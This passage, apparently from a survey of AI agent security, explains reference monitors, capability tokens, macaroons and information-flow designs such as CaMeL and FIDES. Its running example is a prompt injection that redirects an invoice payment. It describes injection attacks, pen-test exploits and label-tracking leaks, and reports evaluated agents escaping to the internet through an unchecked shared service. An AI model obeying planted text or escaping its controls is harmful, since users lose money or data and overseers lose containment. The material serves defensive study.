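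The cases show that a check can run every time and still fail. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had exempted one network command that could also send data out. A monitor that checked every request would still have allowed that command, because the policy exempted it.

### When the checker is a model

Writing a policy for every task is laborious, so a developer may prefer to have a second language model judge each action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that this makes the trusted computing base probabilistic.

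Chance also plays a part in conventional security. Somebody could guess a 128-bit key, but each guess has a probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸ of being right, and as far as anyone knows the attacker can't improve on this much by being clever. A language model's error rate comes with no such assurance. Suppose an agent follows 5% of planted instructions and the checking model misses 2% of the resulting actions. If the two errors were independent, the attack would succeed with probability

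$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$$

or one time in a thousand. They are not independent if the attacker can influence what both models read. The paper cites research in which attackers tuned one piece of text against the main model and another against its guard, and the combination got past both.

The checking model also lacks a precise specification. Proving a monitor correct requires stating which actions it should allow after which histories, and an instruction such as "block anything harmful" doesn't do that.

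AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* likewise recommends deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning. But AWS, which sells such controls, also suggests that specialised agents might replace some of them if the agents turn out to make better decisions than people who manage complicated rules. Such agents might well make fewer mistakes overall, but the company using them could no longer say in advance which actions are impossible.

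### From a sentence to a rule

A deterministic monitor needs exact rules, but people give agents tasks in ordinary language. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and say that the work is done. A suitable policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but forbid everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session.

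Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The agent now needs different permissions, but it has already read text that an attacker may have written, and that text could influence the new policy. The system could clear the agent's memory before working out the new permissions, which is safe but throws away useful context.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a criterion for a correct translation. If *N* is the policy in natural language and *P* is the formal version, they should agree about every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

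$$\forall s,\ \forall a:\quad \mathrm{allowed}_N(s,a) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{allowed}_P(s,a)$$

Nobody can check this directly, because *N* is ambiguous. "Don't share sensitive data" has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as sensitive. Even then, a program comparing the two versions has to interpret the sentence, so its result is only probably correct. The paper calls for translators that at least limit how far *P* can differ from *N*. It finds that existing systems either rely on someone having supplied a correct policy or use a language model to write one without validating the result.

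The monitor must also enforce the rule at a layer where it has the information the rule depends on. An operating system can stop a browser from writing to a folder, but it has no information about which cookies should go to which website, so the browser has to control where cookies go. An agent turns a broad request directly into tool calls, with few layers in between where someone could state a meaningful rule.

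### Tests of working agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a check is at the wrong layer. In 2025, the team at IBM Research ran penetration tests, which are attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses, on two proprietary products.

One was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs in software on GitHub. When a project's owner tags a bug report, the assistant reads it and proposes a fix. Its developers treated the tag as consent to all of the assistant's actions. But a bug report can contain text that the assistant reads but the web page doesn't display, so the owner could approve instructions without seeing them.

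The assistant also had a filter that compared the text of each command with lists of allowed and forbidden patterns. Some allowed commands could start other programs, and the testers used this to run their own code on the machine that hosted the assistant. They could then reach copies of other projects from that machine. The existing security monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

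The other product, a platform for building agents, let users supply their own tools. A debugging interface ran users' code without going through the model, so any safeguards in the model had no effect. When the testers asked for dangerous code through the ordinary interface, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

Two products are a small sample, and the testers could read the first one's source code. They think a determined attacker could have worked out much the same information from outside.

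In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested the same 16 attacks on four open-source agents. They compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, the agent program to the kernel, and tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel. They note that in many agents of this type, the agent program, its tools, its memory and its file access all run with the same privileges, so little protects the monitor from what it is meant to control. For each test, they restored a virtual machine to a clean state and watched for the forbidden event from inside the operating system's kernel. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

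| Agent | Design | Successful attacks | Attacks that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General-purpose assistant | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 16 |
| Nanobot | Small core, under 6,000 lines | 7 | 15 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a priority | 7 | 12 |

IronClaw did less well than its total suggests, since four of the attacks needed features it doesn't have. Nanobot, run with its optional sandbox on, blocked all five attacks on the host system. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one of those five through because of small mistakes. All four agents exposed one user's data to another and sent messages to people they had no reason to contact. Sandboxing worked well where it covered everything, and the researchers conclude that applying it to only some parts leaves the rest open.

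### Two objections

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that external controls will still be needed even if models become robust, which some people dispute. It accepts that better models stop many attacks and that external controls can be expensive and get in the way of useful work. But it says that instructions remain ambiguous however good the model is, and that a model can behave well on one input and badly on a slightly different one. Making the model's output deterministic doesn't solve this, because the attacker can change the input.

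The tests by Pirch and colleagues give some support to both sides. When they replaced the original Qwen3.5 model with GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. The better model therefore helped the agent with the weakest structure much more than one that already had more protection. The researchers didn't rework the OpenClaw attacks for the new model, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

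The opposite objection is that as models become more capable, agents will find ways around external controls. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that agents under evaluation had compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had reached the internet through a shared package service, a route the checks did not cover.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds that failures like this come from applying the principles incompletely, and that designers must include shared services and indirect routes within the boundary. It also points out that people can analyse explicit policies and tighten them safely. If enforcement is correct and the rules keep the same meaning, removing a permission never allows something the old policy blocked, whereas retraining a model doesn't provide this guarantee.

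This reply is only partly convincing, because someone can identify a path that the designers failed to check after any escape, so the explanation would fit almost every failure. Designers need to find all the paths before a capable agent does, and the paper admits that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Anderson made the same complaint about GCOS III, and the remedy is probably also the same, which is to put as few such services as possible inside the boundary and replace the others with programs small enough to analyse.

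### A payment rule for the invoice

In the invoice example, the company wants the assistant to pay what it owes its suppliers. Suppose the assistant submits an order to pay supplier *s* for invoice *i*, sending amount *x* in euros to account *a*. The payment service, which alone holds the bank password, could apply this rule:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{allow}(s,i,a,x) \iff\ & a = \mathrm{account}(s)\\
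& \land\ i \in \mathrm{Unpaid}(s)\\
& \land\ x = \mathrm{due}(i)\\
& \land\ \big(x \le 5000\ \lor\ \mathrm{approved}(s,i,a,x)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The account must be the one on file, the invoice must be unpaid and from that supplier, and the amount must match the ledger. For payments above €5,000, a named employee must also have approved that exact order. The service refuses any payment that fails these checks. Existing products can enforce such rules. For example, AWS offers a gateway that checks individual values in a tool call against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language.

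The rule blocks the payment to account 8820, and it also blocks a payment if a document service changes the amount from €4,200 to €42,000. The assistant can't pay the same invoice twice, as long as the payment service checks the invoice and marks it as paid in a single step. These protections don't depend on how the model reacts to the email.

The rule consists of only four comparisons, but the trusted base also includes the ledger, the supplier file, the software that records approvals and the operating system underneath them. Letting the assistant edit the supplier file, or enter invoices in the ledger without another check, would defeat the rule.

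Human approval is also weaker than it looks in the formula. If the assistant writes the summary the employee reads, planted text can affect it, so the payment service itself should display the order and the ledger entry. AWS recommends that a person make the final decision on any financial transaction, which is stricter than requiring approval only above €5,000. It also warns that people who have to approve too many actions start approving them automatically. An attacker who can get false invoices into the ledger could keep each one just below the €5,000 limit. A rule that applies to each payment separately wouldn't stop this, so the company would also need a limit on the total per supplier or per week.

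The monitor can only block actions. If the planted lines cause the assistant to keep ordering payments to 8820, the service will reject every order, and the real supplier will go unpaid until someone investigates.

The payment rule does not prevent the ledger leak. The company could add a rule that limits the assistant to one attachment per request, but the assistant could copy all forty entries into one file. To catch that, the monitor would need labels that stay with the data and show where the file's contents came from. Letting the assistant read only the ledger entry for the invoice it is paying would also help.

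## Giving each service only the authority it needs

The payment rule checks an order after the assistant has submitted it. A company can also limit which orders the assistant can submit and how much it can read. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines authority as a program's ability to access a resource. If the ledger responds to the assistant's requests, the assistant has authority over it, whether or not the current task requires that access.

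Ambient authority is permission that a program has because of its identity or location, without presenting a specific grant. On a Unix computer, a program opens a file by giving the file's name, and the operating system decides whether to allow it based on which user is running the program. The program never selects which of its permissions to use. A capability, by contrast, is an unforgeable token or reference that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it.

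### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

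Hardy could not find a good check to add to the compiler. It couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to name such files. Refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its own authority and its user's, but some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority.

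The compiler had authority from two sources and could not distinguish between them. Under Hardy's solution, it would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

An agent that holds its user's full credentials can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. The company gives the invoice assistant the authority to pay, the planted email provides the account number, and the bank receives a valid order. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes prompt injection against such agents as the confused-deputy problem, with the attack arriving in text that the agent has to read. The agent is more exposed than the compiler was, because Hardy's user could choose only a file name, while planted text can influence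 which tool the model calls and every value in the call.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy. One test simulated a compromised model by using a fixed call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same call because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list.

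ScopeGate also stopped 48 prepared evasions and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adjusted its attempts after each refusal. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the value "not a number", which passed a simple comparison with the limit. The payments were simulated, and the model had only forty rounds, far fewer than an attacker might use. ScopeGate is a reference monitor, so an agent behind it still has ambient authority over every account on the list.

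### Passing references between objects

*Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) traces the term "capability" to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who used it for an object's name paired with a set of access rights. Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) developed the idea into a model for building systems from parts that do not trust one another. As *Vouchsafe* (2026) summarises it, holding a reference conveys authority, and designers constrain a system by controlling how references spread.

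In this model, an object is a bundle of data and code that can send messages only to objects it has references to. It may start with references, get one by creating a new object, or receive one in a message. To pass on a reference, an object needs references to both the resource and the recipient. So if no path of references connects the document service to the ledger, no sequence of messages between existing objects can create one. The document service can't gain access by guessing the ledger's name, because a name carries no authority.

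A program can narrow a grant by creating a new object that controls access to the old one. Suppose the company's accounts program creates an object with a single operation, "pay", for which the account and amount are already fixed. The assistant receives a reference to this object instead of one to the payment service. Planted text might still make the model call "pay" at the wrong time, but the model can't substitute account 8820 because the call has no field for an account number.

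The accounts program can also revoke the grant. It gives the assistant a reference to an object that forwards messages to the payment object, and it keeps a switch that stops the forwarding. The switch also cuts off any agent the assistant has passed its reference to. Miller and colleagues note that David Redell described this arrangement in 1974.

### A token that can only shrink

References work inside a programming language or operating system that prevents programs from forging them. Services run by different firms need a credential they can send over a network. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposes a token containing an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature.

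The signature uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. The payment service has a secret root key *K*. To create a token, or macaroon, with the identifier *id*, it computes

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id)$$

and gives the holder *id* and *s*₀. The holder can add a caveat *c*₁ by using the old signature as the key for the new one, and later holders can do the same:

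$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Each holder passes on the identifier, the full list of caveats and only the latest signature. It can do this without contacting the payment service.

An agent that receives a token with two caveats can't remove the second, *c*₂. To do so, it would need *s*₁, the signature that preceded *c*₂, but it has only *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) and can't recover *s*₁ from that. Changing *c*₁ is just as hard, because the agent would need *s*₀.

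When someone uses the token, the payment service starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the signature. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. If *Rᵢ* is the set of requests that a token with *i* caveats allows, adding another caveat gives

$$R_{i+1} = R_i \cap \{r : c_{i+1}(r)\} \subseteq R_i$$

so the new token allows the same requests or fewer. This guarantee covers only the new token. The agent that passed it on still has the broader one, and a recipient who obtained both could use either.

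A caveat can also require evidence from another service. For payments above €5,000, the holder might have to present a second macaroon along with the first, issued by an approval service to show that an employee approved the order.

Macaroons are fast. On the machine Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. But only the issuer can check a macaroon, because checking it requires *K*, and anyone with *K* could also create tokens.

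### Tokens for the invoice

Suppose the assistant starts work at 10:00 on invoice 2071, which is already in the ledger. The accounts program, which never reads email, takes the amount from the ledger and the account from the supplier file. It then arranges these tokens:

| Service that issues the token | Holder | What the token allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Assistant | Read the entry for invoice 2071 | 10:15 |
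| File store | Document service | Read the file containing invoice 2071 | 10:05 |
| Payment service | Assistant | Pay €4,200 to the account ending 3391 for invoice 2071 | 10:30 |

The payment token has four caveats:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &: \text{invoice} = 2071 \\
c_2 &: \text{account} = \ldots3391 \\
c_3 &: \text{amount} = 4200 \\
c_4 &: \text{time} < 10{:}30
\end{aligned}
$$

If the planted email makes the assistant order a payment to account 8820, the order fails caveat *c*₂. The assistant could add its own caveat requiring account 8820, but then no order could satisfy both caveats. The ledger token limits a leak to one entry instead of forty, and the document service can't use its token to read the ledger.

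These caveats don't stop the assistant from using the payment token twice before 10:30, and a copy works as well as the original, so the payment rule must still check that an invoice is unpaid. Delegated budgets create a similar problem. In *AgentCap* (2026), a token passed to another agent can't have a larger budget of calls or a later expiry time than the original, and it must allow fewer further delegations. Under those conditions alone, an agent with a budget of one call could give two others a budget of one each, so the gateway has to count all of their calls together.

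### Delegated credentials for agents

Many web services grant access through OAuth, a standard in which an authorisation server issues tokens to programs. According to *AIP* (2026), a program can't reduce the authority of an OAuth token it holds and has to ask the server for a new one. Agents that split tasks among many others would have to do this at every step, or pass on more authority than the next agent needs.

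*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to avoid these requests. In performance tests, it narrowed tokens 30 times faster than OAuth's token exchange and used as little as a third of the bandwidth. A central service still verifies each token when an agent uses it. The design also assumes that the code around each model forwards tokens correctly, even if the model misbehaves.

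*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports a small security test of a broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, that issues narrowed tokens, ties each one to a particular agent and checks every tool call. The test included a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent. All four attacks succeeded without the broker and failed with it. The test shows that the broker handles the cases it was meant for, but gives little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who looks for mistakes in its code.

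Using HMAC does not by itself narrow authority as it is delegated. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents in a group shared one signing key. Any of them could produce a valid authorisation, so a valid signature showed that a group member had created it, but not that its permissions matched those the original user had granted. A macaroon avoids this problem because holders receive a signature derived from the root key, never the key itself.

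*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead limits an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain that delegated the task. It presents this as a structural solution to the confused deputy problem, but that claim seems too strong. The intruder who wrote the planted text never delegated anything, so the intruder's lack of permission doesn't reduce what the assistant can do. If the company's clerk and the assistant may both pay any account, this limit still allows the payment to 8820.

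### Capabilities across networks and in hardware

OCapN, the Object Capability Network, extends object references across machines. Tallon's *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network* describes how one machine can pass another a reference to an object on a third, using certificates to secure the handover. A program can then send messages to the remote object much as it would to a local one.

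The OCapN group has a test suite that checks whether software follows its draft specifications. Two versions of Goblins, a programming environment from the Spritely Institute, and an independent Haskell implementation have passed it. Passing shows that an implementation follows the protocol, but not that it can resist attack. OCapN describes the protocol as "still pre-specification", and Goblins 0.18.0, released in 2026, is incompatible with earlier versions because the draft changed. Thompson and Lemmer-Webber also report in *Spritely Goblins v0.18.0* that the release fixed a signing oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker obtain signatures on data of the attacker's choosing. The flaw was in the code that authenticates one type of network connection. That code is part of the trusted base even though it makes no decisions about permissions.

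In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, serefayar proposes running each agent in its own isolated unit and giving it references to the services it needs. The article warns of a steep learning curve and immature tools, and it gives no test results for the design.

Endo applies the same model to JavaScript. It can run code in a compartment that has no access to files or the network except through references that another program passes in. The Endo Familiar demonstration, which builds on this work, can show that people are able to use such a system, but testing how well the isolation holds would require attacking it.

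CHERI puts capabilities in the processor. An ordinary program refers to memory by a number, and a programming error can turn that number into the address of something else. Light Blue Touchpaper, a University of Cambridge security blog, explains that a CHERI capability also contains the limits of the memory area, the permitted operations, and a hidden one-bit tag. Writing ordinary data over a capability clears the tag, which makes the capability unusable. Code can reduce a capability's range or permissions but cannot increase them.

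Arm built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello. Researchers used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that no code running on the design can gain capabilities beyond those it can already reach. The guarantee lasts until control passes to another security domain. They found three flaws in the design that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm fixed them before manufacture. The proof doesn't cover whether the physical chip matches the design, what an attacker could learn from timing, or the system software that manages memory addresses.

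CHERI could stop a memory error in the document service's file reader from exposing other customers' files. It would not affect the assistant's order to pay account 8820, because the order involves no memory error.

### Revocation, auditing and usability

Miller and colleagues argue that a capability can be revoked with a forwarder, which makes the reference useless even though only its holder can delete it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain that earlier "proofs" of the common claim that capabilities cannot be revoked considered only which programs had access to what, and so missed limits that the programs in between could enforce. A forwarder has to stay running, however. For network tokens, Birgisson and colleagues suggest short lifetimes, lists of revoked tokens, or caveats that require fresh evidence from another service. Checking a list brings back some of the central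 lookups that macaroons avoid, but the invoice tokens expire within half an hour, so the company would seldom need a revocation list.

Another objection is that capabilities can't be kept from spreading. In 1984 Earl Boebert described a program with low clearance that writes a capability into memory, where a program with high clearance reads it and uses it to leak secrets. Miller and colleagues answer that most capability systems separate capabilities from data, so a program allowed to read the data can't obtain the capability. They accept that Boebert's argument holds where a capability is just a string of bits.

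A macaroon is a string of bits, so it can be copied. If a payment token were in the model's input, text planted by an attacker could make the model copy the token into an email. The agent program should therefore keep tokens out of the model's input and attach them to the model's calls afterwards. The payment service should also check that the sender is the token's intended holder, as the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* does.

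*Capability Myths Demolished* does not address auditing. An administrator can read an access list to see who may use the ledger, but holders may have passed a capability on several times since it was issued. The company could give each agent a separate token and log every use. Even then, the log would not show unused copies, and a macaroon's caveats don't record who added them.

The paper doesn't address usability either. Hardy reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. But those systems were built on capabilities from the start. Hardy warns that adding capabilities to an existing system, as most companies would, can combine the disadvantages of both approaches. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. The security researcher Peter Gutmann (2015)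 objects more broadly that *Capability Myths Demolished* relies on carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. KeyKOS, an operating system Hardy helped design, partly answers this objection, because it did use capabilities to confine programs, but it doesn't show that ordinary developers would find capabilities easy to use.

### What narrow grants leave open

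An agent can misuse a capability it rightly holds. If an intruder has put a false invoice in the ledger, the accounts program will issue a valid token to pay it. An assistant that holds tokens for 200 suppliers can also be tricked into choosing the wrong one. Miller and colleagues similarly warn about programs that try every key they have until one works. The company can reduce this risk by starting a new copy of the assistant for each invoice and giving it tokens for that invoice only.

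Someone also has to decide how narrow each grant should be. *Objects as Secure Capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes an operating system without ambient authority, in which programs still had to declare what they needed and a "capability oracle" decided what to give them. For invoices, ordinary code can make this decision from the ledger, because every payment follows the same pattern. For a request such as "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?", an example from CAPMAS, someone or something has to work out that the agent needs to read both project and personnel records.

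CAPMAS does this with a small model that compares the request with descriptions of the available permissions and grants a limited number of the closest matches. In tests with more than 3,100 operations to choose from, it found the right set for about 90% of requests, within 17 milliseconds. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had if given all of the user's authority. The model's mistakes can't give an agent more authority than the user has, but within that limit the macaroon enforces whatever the model chose. Veski and colleagues acknowledge that a token that can only lose permissions may still start with too many.

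Grants that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The assistant needs to read a ledger entry and send a file to the document service, and by doing both it can leak the entry. AgentCap's tokens can list combinations of grants that the system should refuse. To enforce such a rule, the gateway has to track which other grants an agent holds, and the rule could still miss a case where one agent reads the entry and another sends it. Catching that case requires labels that travel with the data. CaMeL, a design for agents, uses such labels and also calls them "capabilities".

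## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Access checks alone can't stop the ledger leak, because the assistant's job requires it to both read the ledger and send files to the document service.

Information-flow control means labelling data by source and sensitivity, and enforcing rules on where it may go and what it may influence. Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics of the labels in 1976. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, the property such labels are usually meant to ensure. Several designs for AI agents now build on both ideas.

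### Labels that combine

Denning's labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join, and a greatest lower bound. The order ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data with label ℓ₁ may flow to a place with label ℓ₂. A value *z* computed from *x* and *y* gets the join of their labels,

$$\ell(z) = \ell(x) \sqcup \ell(y)$$

so it is at least as restricted as anything that went into it.

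In the simplest lattice for secrecy, "public" is below "secret", and a mixture of the two is secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer lattice, in which a label is the set of people who may read the data. Joining two labels keeps only the readers in both sets. For integrity, "trusted" is below "untrusted", so anything that depends partly on untrusted data is untrusted. A full label pairs a secrecy label with an integrity label.

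| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoice | Untrusted | Company, supplier, document service |
| Ledger entries | Trusted | Company |
| File containing both | Untrusted | Company |

If the assistant copies ledger entries into the invoice file, the new file's label is the join of the two original labels. The document service is no longer among the file's permitted readers, so the monitor blocks the transfer.

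### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer considered users who issue commands to a shared system. One group does not interfere with another if erasing all of the first group's commands would change nothing that the second group sees. For a program *F* that turns a starting state into a result, a common way to write the same idea is

$$\forall s_1, s_2:\quad s_1 =_{\mathsf{L}} s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; F(s_1) =_{\mathsf{L}} F(s_2)$$

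where $=_{\mathsf{L}}$ means that two states agree on all public data. If two starting states differ only in their secrets, the results must look the same to anyone who sees only public data. The integrity version uses $=_{\mathsf{T}}$, which means that two states agree on all trusted data. Changing the untrusted inputs must then leave every trusted result as it was.

If two copies of the company differed only in the debts to other suppliers recorded in their ledgers, noninterference for secrecy would require both to send the document service exactly the same messages. If the two copies had the same ledger but received different emails, noninterference for integrity would require them to make the same payments. That is stricter than the company wants, because it would also stop a genuine invoice from triggering a payment, so practical systems need exceptions.

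A monitor observes one run of a program and can't compare it with another, so it relies on labels. These labels must track what the data influences as well as where it is copied. Suppose a program sends "hello" to the document service only if the ledger shows that the company owes more than €100,000. The message contains no ledger data, but its arrival reveals that the debt exceeds that amount. This is called an implicit flow, and to catch it, the monitor must label the decisions that led to each step.

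### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison explains both designs in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The 2023 design used two language models. A privileged model took the user's request and called tools, but never read untrusted text. A quarantined model read the untrusted text but had no tools, and the privileged model referred to its answers by name without seeing them.

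"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, identifies a gap in splitting an agent into a privileged and a quarantined model. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the right document to the wrong person. The attacker has changed the data passed between the agent's steps while leaving the steps themselves the same.

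In CaMeL, the privileged model therefore writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program and labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each label as a record of the value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". This makes the interpreter a reference monitor whose decisions can also depend on where the arguments came from.

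Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice that the supplier emailed today. The planning model might write:

```
email  = latest_email(supplier)
number = ask_quarantined_model("Which invoice is this?", email)
fields = document_service(email.attachment)
pay(number, account=fields.account, amount=fields.amount)
```

The planning model receives only the employee's request and the list of tools, and it writes the plan before the interpreter fetches the email. The white text in the email therefore can't add a step that sends out ledger entries. The quarantined model reads the white text and may follow it, but it can do no more harm than return a wrong invoice number.

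The document service may still return account 8820. The interpreter labels that value with its sources, the email and the document service. The policy for `pay` requires an account from a trusted source, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee to approve it. It would do the same if the intruder had only changed the account number printed on the invoice, since the label doesn't depend on whether the text contains an instruction.

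A better plan would take the account from the supplier file and the amount from the ledger. The account would then be trusted because the employee named the supplier. The amount would still be untrusted because the plan looks it up using an invoice number from the email, which lets the sender choose which invoice's amount is paid. A strict policy would therefore refuse this payment too, unless the employee had named invoice 2071 in the request.

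Somebody has to write these policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, along with the risk that users will approve requests automatically, which AWS also warns about. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires users to think about policies.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time and can change course in response to what it has seen. The system keeps a label for the conversation so far. When a tool returns data that would raise this label, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model the variable's name in its place, leaving the rest of the result visible. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.

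Sometimes the model's next step depends on what a variable contains. If the model reads the contents, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the system blocks consequential calls from then on. FIDES lets the model instead query an isolated model whose answer must have a fixed type, such as yes or no. In the invoice example, the query might be whether the email contains an invoice. An attacker who controls the email controls the answer, but the answer carries only one bit of information. FIDES records the type in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

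A policy can also set different rules for different arguments of a tool call. For example, it may require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source but allow untrusted text in the body. This protects the choice of recipient, but a planted instruction can still make the isolated model produce an empty or misleading summary.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers the copying of secret data but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent called. FIDES doesn't aim for full noninterference, which they consider too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after the agent had read a secret.

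### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that pair a task with an attack.

The reported share of tasks that CaMeL completes differs between versions of its paper. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites the earlier figure, 67%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the later one, 77% with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack succeeded within the limits that the CaMeL paper sets for the attacker. The protection used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

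The FIDES results below come from the September 2025 version and use GPT-4o. The "basic" agent puts everything it reads into one conversation. The counts of successful attacks exclude cases that Costa and colleagues checked by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. The task figures are simple averages over the four environments, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
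|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, whichever agent they protected. Under those checks, FIDES raised task completion by about eight percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the stronger o1 model. It still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some of the losses came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names, which a better model should make less often. Costa and colleagues don't give an overall figure for cost.

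The zero result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company would not have a list of the fields that attacks use. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as "trusted", which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

### Leaks in the tracking

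Label tracking is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found several faults in CaMeL's interpreter. Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text, for example, made the value trusted. Another fault is a version of a leak that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s:

```
a = True
b = True
if debt > 100000: a = False
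if a: b = False
if b: send("hello", outsider)
```

If the debt is large, the third line sets `a` to false and the interpreter marks `a` as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `b` stays true and keeps its public label, and the last line sends the message. If the debt is small, `b` becomes false and no message is sent. The outsider learns whether the debt is large, but no value labeled secret reaches the last line, because the interpreter raises labels only on the branch that runs.

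CaMeL retries failed plans using ordinary Python code outside its interpreter, where data carries no labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. By repeating attempts, an attacker could extract the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, the agent language introduced earlier, to rule out faults of this kind. It stops a run that tries to change a public conversation because of a secret condition. Stopping can itself reveal something, which is why its noninterference theorem is only termination-insensitive. Take two starting states that an observer can't tell apart, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of what the observer sees after each. The theorem states that some distribution ω, with total probability at most one, is at least as large as both at every outcome. If *d*(μ) is the probability that a run never delivers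 a result, the statistical distance between the two satisfies

$$\Delta(\mu,\nu) \le \frac{d(\mu)+d(\nu)}{2}$$

The two distributions are identical if every run finishes, and at most 0.02 apart if 2% of runs on each side fail to finish. The theorem holds even for code that a model writes during the run, and the Lean proof assistant has checked it. But the theorem treats tools and data sources as part of the program, so a developer who connects real ones must still label their data correctly and put checks on the sensitive calls.

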